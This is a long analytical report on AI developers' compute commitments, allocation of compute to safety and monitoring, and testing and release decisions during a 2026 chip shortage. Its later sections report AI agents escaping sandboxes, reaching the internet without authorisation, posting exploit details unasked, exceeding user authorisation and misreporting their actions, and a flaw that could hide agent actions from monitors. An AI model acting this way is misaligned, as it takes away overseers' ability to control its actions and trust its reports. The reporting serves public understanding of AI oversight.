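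The first six contracts total about $517 billion, and Anthropic can leave them only in narrow circumstances. The remaining $266–291 billion is much less certain, because it consists of a contract Anthropic can cancel, an estimate, and a deal with no fixed sum. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) also criticizes MarketWatch's similar total of $807 billion for mixing commitments with potential spending.

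The press totals were nevertheless too low. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic put its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That figure excludes another $150–175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed sums. The original filing had mentioned deals without describing them, so nobody could have counted them all.

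Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The payments extend to 2045, so the amount due soon is a better measure of the pressure on Anthropic than the total.

### Renting from a rival

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI's chatbot, Grok, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). The deal included all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, xAI's two main data centres had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s in total. Later agreements raise the rent to $3.1 billion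 a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed compute, which it expected to do in December.

The arrangement appears to have made SpaceX less of a competitor. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk reportedly told engineers to prioritize revenue per GPU over AI benchmark scores (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

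But SpaceX kept developing its own models. When it announced the deal, it was training its next model, Grok 5, at its other large data centre, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026). In October, Musk said SpaceX had tried to rent compute elsewhere for serving Grok's users, to free more of its own for training, but had found none (Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*). SpaceX planned to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, several times what it expected to have at the end of 2026.

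The rent is also a fixed payment for capacity, so SpaceX earns no more if Claude does well and has little reason to hold Grok back for Anthropic's sake. Google has a greater interest in Anthropic's success because it owns shares in the company as well as supplying it, but it still develops its own models.

Renting compute probably speeds up the race among the leading developers, because it moves GPUs from a developer with spare capacity to one whose customers are waiting. It may also reduce the number of serious competitors, which makes disaster less likely in some race models, but OpenAI and Google remain close rivals of Anthropic.

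The short notice period also creates a risk that developers will reserve more compute elsewhere than they need, because they could lose a large data centre in three months. In November, Anthropic executives said the SpaceX agreement would not continue beyond mid-2027, while Musk insisted that Anthropic wanted to rent much more. Meta debated giving Anthropic some of its chips and decided against it for the time being. Meta may have needed the chips itself, though the decision could also be read as an attempt to deny a rival compute.

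### Did developers buy more than they needed?

Anthropic's purchase commitments roughly kept pace with its sales in early 2026. Its minimum commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose 4.8-fold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. Its annualised revenue rose 5.2-fold, from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion by May. Customers also wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and in March it began limiting their use at busy times, so the commitments seem to have been a response to demand rather than panic.

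Anthropic may still turn out to have bought too much compute, depending on demand several years from now. It responded to a sudden rise in sales with contracts that run into the 2030s, but the rise may not last, and a bullwhip effect can start this way.

The evidence of over-ordering is stronger for smaller companies. According to the Hindustan Times, some signed for more capacity than they needed because supply was uncertain. Others expected rapid growth that never came and had to resell the capacity they didn't use. Only the first group was rush buying, though both ended up with idle GPUs.

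Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud computing, found that organisations were using only 5 percent of their GPU capacity on average. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that the company blamed hoarding. The figure covers ordinary businesses rather than frontier developers, and Cast AI profits from convincing customers that they waste GPUs. Low average use can also come from legitimate needs, such as keeping enough capacity for the busiest hour.

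An analyst at GF Securities estimated that SpaceX wanted 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation racks for 2027 and would get about 20,000, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia has confirmed these figures. If they are right, Nvidia is rationing racks, but they don't show whether SpaceX needed all 30,000.

In December 2026, brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*) that some AI start-ups had rented too much compute and were quietly looking for others to take the excess. According to 聯合新聞網, one was a well-known company that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Prices for multi-year contracts had also fallen sharply. TechCrunch suggested instead that there were enough buyers but the compute was held by the wrong companies. It relied on stable price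 indices, which draw mostly on specialist GPU rental companies rather than the much larger cloud providers.

Rush buying would lead to resales like these, but so could bad forecasts. Another broker had always expected developers to rent out their GPUs between training runs, which is simply good management. None of the reports identifies a frontier developer as a reseller. Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older type of GPU, and SpaceX began offering them to others for about $5 an hour each, below the market price of $6.53. Anthropic may have had too many GPUs or been expecting newer ones.

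### Could fixed payments hurry a release?

One argument is that a developer with large fixed bills will release models sooner because it needs the revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its obligations for the following year average almost $18 billion a quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so its sales must grow considerably to cover these obligations and its other costs.

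A fixed compute bill doesn't necessarily make delaying a release much more expensive. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million in sales, and serving customers costs 15 percent of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If the developer pays for compute only as it uses it, the delay also saves $15 million, so the net cost is $85 million. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer saves nothing, and the delay costs the full $100 million. The contract may also make testing cheaper, since testers can use GPUs that the developer has already paid for and would otherwise leave idle.

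Pressure is much stronger when a developer might run out of money or break a condition of its funding. Anthropic has agreed to at least one such condition. It may pay some of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). On the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also exchange the notes for shares at 15 percent below the market price, at the expense of existing shareholders. An executive close to missing the revenue conditions would have a clear reason to want a new model on sale before the deadline.

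Anthropic didn't appear to be in immediate financial danger. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the following year's obligations. It was also about to raise more by selling shares. OpenAI may have been under more strain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned colleagues that compute costs might grow faster than revenue (TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*). By December the company was struggling to raise $20 billion, down from the $30 billion it first sought. A start-up with a three-year contract and no successful product is the most exposed, though its models are usually less capable.

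Fixed payments could also discourage a deliberate slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. If they did, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers nearly everything it had promised and might have less revenue to pay them.

None of this shows that a payment has ever shortened a test. The most direct confirmation would be an internal document in which managers cite a compute bill or a revenue condition as their reason for refusing to postpone a launch. Outsiders could instead compare testing periods before and after bills rise on known dates. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft began in November 2026, and its SpaceX rent was due to reach the full rate in December. The argument will look much stronger if Anthropic's testing periods shrink after such increases while those of Google, which has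 large profits from other businesses, stay the same.

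## How a developer divides scarce compute between customers, research and safety

After a developer secures compute, its managers still have to decide who uses it. The same GPU can serve customers in the afternoon, help train the next model at night, or run a safety experiment at either time. According to Axios, Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours. A safety team that can run experiments overnight may therefore lose little when customer demand is high during the day, although it then has to compete with training runs.

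Chips aren't perfectly interchangeable. Gan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment that suits them poorly. But customers, capability research and safety mostly compete for a single pool of compute.

### Where Anthropic's compute went

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its filing shows how much of this went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated how the company divided the rest.

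| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

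Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two thirds. Anthropic said throughout that customers wanted more compute than it had, so their share should have risen if the company had simply put them first.

This suggests that Anthropic valued research compute very highly. Its revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Another dollar spent on serving customers might have brought in less than that average, but probably still a lot. Gan infers that, to keep chips for research, Anthropic sold less than customers would have bought.

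The accounts have no line for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic published a separate estimate for the week of 13–20 July. About 6 percent of its research compute went to safety work, and the share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher.

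If that week was typical and the whole $5.93 billion went to research, safety received about $360 million of compute in half a year, or 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent Gan assumes in his models. The estimate is rough because staff use some of that compute for ordinary work and Anthropic labelled the July jobs on a best-effort basis. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its total safety effort (凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)).

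A single week can't show whether the shortage reduced the share. For that, Anthropic would need a comparable figure from before late 2025.

### What developers cut when compute ran short

The visible cuts affected products and customers. OpenAI took the web and app versions of Sora offline on 26 April 2026 and planned to shut down the Sora API in September. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for compute the company could use soon, and that it was shelving projects because it didn't have enough (The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*).

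Anthropic kept its products but served them less reliably. Its API worked 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, with almost 23 hours of failures. Established cloud companies aim for 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of failures in that time. The founder of Retool, a software company, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages. In late March, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times and temporarily doubled the usage it allowed at quiet times.

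Limiting how much customers can use can put a developer at a disadvantage against its rivals. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double the amount its own customers could use, Axios reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much compute.

Nvidia put customers ahead of its own researchers. In *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group there, said his team's main complaint was a lack of GPUs. When he asked for more, Nvidia's chief executive would reply that "those are sold". Nvidia could sell each GPU it keeps for research for more than $30,000. Catanzaro's group responded by making its Nemotron models more efficient, and Nemotron got more resources as it gained attention inside the company. A safety team competing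 in the same way would have to persuade managers that its work mattered to the company's future.

None of these reports mentions a safety team losing compute. This is only weak evidence that safety teams were spared, because users don't notice a cancelled safety experiment the way they notice an app closing, and Friar did not name all the projects OpenAI had shelved. The clearest public complaint from a safety team about compute is older and concerns a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

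### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, when GPUs were very scarce, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to *superintelligence alignment* over the next four years. This research aims to ensure that AI systems act as their developers intend even when they are far more capable than people. The company set up a team for the work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

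Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in the preceding months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people in reporting that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

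OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has provided since making its pledge in July 2023. The pledge was also vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. It could mean a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips for all four years, or an equivalent amount of computing at any time before July 2027. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the safety team too little compute for three years without breaking the pledge.

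The pledge has also become easier to keep, because it refers to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's compute has doubled every year since then, the pledged amount was only 2.5 percent of the total by mid-2026. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute every year would have expected eight times as much.

The episode supports the claim that managers may leave a safety team short when they divide compute, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a shortage. Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities, and he was describing the months before May 2024, when the GPU shortage was already easing. OpenAI then disbanded the team, so nobody could see whether its share of compute would have recovered once chips were plentiful.

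### The growing cost of monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI announced closer monitoring as a safety measure. It had paused some frontier training after its agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) puts the monitoring's compute overhead at about 20%.

The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and examine the model's internal activity for each token it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to increasingly capable AI agents, which analyse them and decide what to do. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all use of its Astra model, and for some training and testing of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

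The 20 percent is compute on top of the inference being monitored, and this overhead varies with the workload. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure does not mean OpenAI devotes a fifth of its chips or staff to alignment. The figure is also unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

Even so, monitoring could take a lot of compute. A developer that used half its compute for monitored inference would need another 10 percent of its total for the monitoring, or twice what Gan assumes for safety research. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic screens every action by its agents on its main internal platform before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

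OpenAI therefore gave more compute to monitoring, one kind of safety work, during a shortage and after an embarrassing incident. This counts against the view that developers always cut safety first when chips are scarce. But monitoring may also take compute from other safety work. It needs more compute with every agent a developer runs, whereas managers can delay a research project without anything visibly going wrong. A developer could use more compute for safety overall and still have less for finding out why its models misbehave.

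### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research, and Gan asks which should give it up. His scenario covers the same 18 months as his race model, ending when AI surpasses human experts, and has the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. As before, these inputs are assumptions and the results are not forecasts.

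A regulator can move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the period. Gan assumes that this value is proportional to the square root of the compute customers get, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent reduces their compute by 22 percent but the value by only 11.5 percent. Safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent.

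Giving safety research more compute early also lowers the risk. If its share starts above a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, customers lose the same total value but the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent. This works because early findings reduce all later danger, and because customers give up less while models are weak and chips are few. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

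Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. The developer spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, but safety researchers also have more time before it reaches the next one. In Gan's baseline the extra time matters more, so a point taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

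This still harms customers indirectly, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. How much the wait hurts them depends on how much of that compute they could use.

| Share of all compute that customers can use afterwards | Increase in service value when the period ends | Cheaper source of extra safety compute |
|---|---|---|
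| 45% | 13% | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 34% | Neither |
| 95% | 64% | Customers |

The 63.5 percent threshold changes a lot under different assumptions. If the value of services rises more slowly with compute than a square root, each chip taken from a rationed customer causes a greater loss, and taking compute from capability research can cause a smaller loss than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. If the value rises faster, taking compute from customers can cause the smaller loss, even when they couldn't use any more.

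Gan also finds that if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the developer should move some of it elsewhere in every case. He applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that share includes free users, staff's own use of Claude and safety work. The figure from Tom's Hardware, which excludes free users, is about 66 percent, and removing safety and internal use could bring it below 64. Gan accepts that the accounts don't settle the question.

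His results depend even more on how well safety research works. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe before and after the developer moves enough compute from customers to safety to raise safety's share to 14.5 percent for the whole period.

| Assumption | Safety has 5% | Safety has 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
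| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| The danger continues after the period | Over 99.9% | 99% |

In the last two cases, nearly tripling the compute for safety makes almost no difference. Even in the baseline, doubling it speeds up safety learning by only a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute and that compute has diminishing returns for the other half.

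The model describes a regulator that cares about danger and customers, and it includes no sudden shortage. A profit-seeking developer might choose differently. It may see safety research as the easiest thing to cut, because that research brings in little revenue and does not put it ahead of its rivals.

### Would a reserved share help?

One remedy is to reserve a share of compute for safety that managers can't take for other uses. Safety research would then shrink only in line with total compute. Otherwise, a 5 percent shortfall can wipe out a safety budget of 5 percent if managers protect everything else.

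The AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries and other costs as well as compute, but a third of research compute would be more than five times the share that Anthropic reported. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety.

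OpenAI's pledge shows why the wording of a compute commitment matters. A fixed amount doesn't fall in a shortage but becomes trivial as the company grows, while a percentage provides more compute as the company grows but less in a shortage. A rule could require whichever is larger, for example 5 percent of current compute or the amount that safety research used the year before. It should also set the amount due each month.

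A reserve can waste chips if a safety team lacks the staff or ideas to use them. The developer could lend out idle capacity overnight, as long as the team could get it back on demand. Managers can also meet a target by relabelling work, which is harder to fix. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Under Anthropic's rule, work that serves both purposes equally counts as capability research. Another developer could count all such work as safety and report a much higher safety share without reallocating any chips.

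In Gan's model, raising safety's share to 14.5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58 percent if safety work does not advance capability. If each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as ordinary research does, the chance is only slightly higher, at about 59 percent. Relabelling ordinary capability research as safety would not lower the chance of catastrophe.

Monitoring needs its own rule. If it counted as safety research, the developer in the earlier example, which spends 10 percent of its compute on monitoring, could meet a 10 percent target without doing any research.

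Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute from its chips, and research cited by Gan finds that cloud companies can tell training from inference. Neither method separates safety research from capability research, because a safety experiment may train and run models just as any other experiment does. The division is even harder to check at Anthropic, which states in its filing that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

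An auditor inside the company could better estimate the share of compute spent on safety by choosing past weeks at random, sampling jobs in proportion to the compute they used, and asking the researchers what each job was for. If 24 of 400 sampled jobs were safety work, the estimate would be 6 percent, give or take about 2 points. This is precise enough to refute a company's claim of 20 percent but not a claim of 7 percent.

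Both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps towards such checks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. OpenAI says they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from auditing how it divides compute. Anthropic's plan is closer to what a reserve would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will track measures like those it published, which include the division of compute.

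A developer that reserves a large share of its compute for safety may fall behind rivals that don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety there. A small reserve would be easier to sustain. At Anthropic, raising safety's share of research compute from 6 to 10 percent would take about 4 percent of the compute now used for other research. If progress varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, capability research would slow by only about 2 percent.

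## Testing and release decisions during the shortage

Managers can cut a safety team's time as well as its chips. Some of the best-known complaints about rushed tests date from 2024 and early 2025, when GPUs were becoming easier to rent. In 2026, when GPUs were scarce, developers more often made news by holding models back.

### Rushed tests before the shortage

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Washington Post, managers had already settled on a May launch, and the staff who check for catastrophic risks had to fit their tests into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. The company denied cutting corners.

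In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. The newspaper attributed the shorter testing periods to competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster. Automation can speed up tests that use a fixed list of questions, but specialists still need time to devise new ways to misuse a model. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

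Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google called the early version experimental and said it had tested the model. During those weeks, people were using the model but outsiders couldn't check the tests. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were inadequate.

Anthropic faced a different complaint that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, which require stronger protections for more dangerous models. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company hadn't fully done so, because it lacked the detailed tests meant to warn of that level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its policy did describe the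 abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

The chip shortage clearly affected only one well-known release in this period. In February 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-4.5, a very large model, first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the next week, when subscribers on cheaper plans would also get the model. The shortage delayed access for most users, but nobody seems to have claimed that it shortened testing.

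### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but gave access to only about 50 companies and other organisations that build or maintain important software. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that defenders needed time to fix them before a wider release. In one test, researchers asked an early version to break out of its closed environment and message a colleague. It succeeded, and also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* finds the company's case for caution credible.

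But Anthropic was also short of chips. Before the announcement, it accidentally made public a draft blog post that called Mythos "very expensive" to serve. The draft said the company would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*. In April, Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, judges that, of the AI companies short of compute, Anthropic was in the most difficult position. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that scarcity probably influenced the decision. It notes that three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw.

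Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains why a company might hold back its best product. Chips running Mythos can't also run older models, and Anthropic already had more customers for those models than it could serve. Suppose a company called Alder earns $4 an hour from each GPU, and all its GPUs are busy running an old model. Customers would pay three times as much for an answer from a new model, but each answer takes four times as much computing, so each GPU would earn only $3 an hour. Alder therefore loses no revenue by testing the new model for another month. If it had idle GPUs, the delay would cost it $3 an hour for each one the new model could have used.

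By the same logic, Alder has a reason to release a small, efficient model quickly. If the model gives equally good answers with half the computing, Alder can earn $8 an hour from each GPU while customers are queueing. A shortage may therefore leave more time to test the largest models, which are often the most dangerous, and less time to test efficient ones.

Stratechery suggests that Anthropic had another commercial motive for keeping Mythos from the public, which was to make it harder to copy. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

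The model's later release helps to separate these explanations, although the date alone does not. Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June. By then it had stronger safeguards, but it had also agreed in May to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The terms of the release are more informative:

- The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. It also told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that its own staff and outsiders had tried to break the safeguards before release.
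- Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, went only to selected partners. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, so the cost of serving it can't explain why Anthropic kept it from everyone else.
- Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June and then had to buy credits. Anthropic said it would restore normal access when it had enough capacity, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports. Safety can't explain this limit, since anyone willing to pay could still use the model.

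In June, users faced limits on what they could ask, for safety reasons, and on how much they could use, because compute was short. Safety and compute probably both mattered in April too. The security risk was a good enough reason by itself to hold Mythos back, and the lack of chips meant there was little to lose by doing so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He was defending the company against a critic and may be overstating the loss. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model widely before its new capacity arrived, caution accounts for less than four months of lost sales.

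### Staged release with too few chips

In a staged release, a developer offers a model to a few users first and widens access later. They can find faults while the damage is still small, and defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tool. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared a flood of convincing misinformation. That fear proved exaggerated, but the delay did little harm.

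A developer that lacks chips has to limit access anyway, so it may as well choose the first users in a way that makes the release somewhat safer. Mythos went first to organisations that could fix the flaws it found, whereas the first people to get GPT-4.5 were those who paid most.

The developer also has to wait for its safeguards if the chips arrive first. Suppose Alder needs eight weeks to finish its safeguards. If the chips for a wide launch take 12 weeks to arrive, Alder can't launch widely before the safeguards are ready, and it has four weeks to spare. If the chips take only four weeks, Alder could launch early, so keeping its promise to wait means choosing to leave them partly unused for four weeks.

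Too little compute can also make the first stage of a release too small. In the spring, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations. White House officials objected, mainly on security grounds, but some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many without slowing the government's own use. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access, so restricting the model to 50 organisations may not have kept it from outsiders. Giving more defenders access can get more software fixed, but it also adds places from which the model could leak.

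By 26 June, government permission had become another reason for restricted access. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported the release on the same day OpenAI launched a new model on a limited basis.

Releasing a new model in stages does not prevent mistakes in products already on sale. Between 4 March and 16 April, Anthropic made three changes that damaged Claude Code, its programming tool. It reduced the tool's default level of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and limited how much it could write between steps. Nolan reports that many users suspected the company of saving compute. Less reasoning does save compute, although Anthropic said its aim was faster answers. The bug is harder to explain as an attempt to save compute, because it used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic had reversed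 or fixed all three changes by 20 April, and called them engineering mistakes. The changes show carelessness during a shortage, but they are weaker evidence that the shortage caused it.

### Pauses, and a dropped promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on when to train and release dangerous models. It had previously promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. GPU rents were already rising, but the new condition doesn't refer to chip supply. A shortage could still affect the decision by changing Anthropic's lead. A pause would become more likely if chips ran short only at OpenAI and Google, and less likely if they ran short only at Anthropic.

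OpenAI made no such change, but it paused training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the company's largest planned run remained on hold after that, while smaller runs continued so that staff could test the new protections. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

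On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, although OpenAI says they found no easy way to do so without alerting its monitors. The company fixed what they found and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

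Outsiders could not confirm that 11 days were enough. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

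OpenAI also gave up a launch, confirming on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the problem, in which training a model to persist with hard tasks also made it more likely to act without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up less by withholding an improved version than it would have by withholding its only flagship.

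Anthropic made a comparable sacrifice earlier in development when it delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to protect it against theft, as it disclosed in its October share filing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Protecting its own property is partly a business decision, but Anthropic still waited while others kept training. This complicates Mowshowitz's reading of the same filing, that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It may be willing to pause briefly for a specific problem but not to slow down in general.

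Anthropic also suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests after four of its models reached real computer systems during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Stopping the tests was the careful choice because they had become dangerous, though it would look like a decline in caution to anyone who measured caution by counting tests.

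### Outside testers' time and access

Outside testers had limited access to models as well as short deadlines. Axios reported in July 2026 that researchers often had to share a single connection to a new model. The developer capped how fast they could send requests, and they reached the cap too quickly to run large tests before the launch. Their tests also needed more compute as models became able to do longer tasks.

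An overall shortage of chips probably doesn't explain why developers imposed those caps. OpenAI's API was processing 15 billion tokens a minute in March 2026, so a large test using 10 billion tokens would equal 40 seconds of its traffic. A model may run on only a few machines before launch, which could make the cap tighter for a while, but a company that wanted a thorough outside test could find the compute.

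Higher compute prices are a more serious problem for the testers. They are small organisations that pay for much of their own computing and can't pass the cost on to customers. They also have costs unrelated to chips. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a customer wanted a test in which models would find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. His company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

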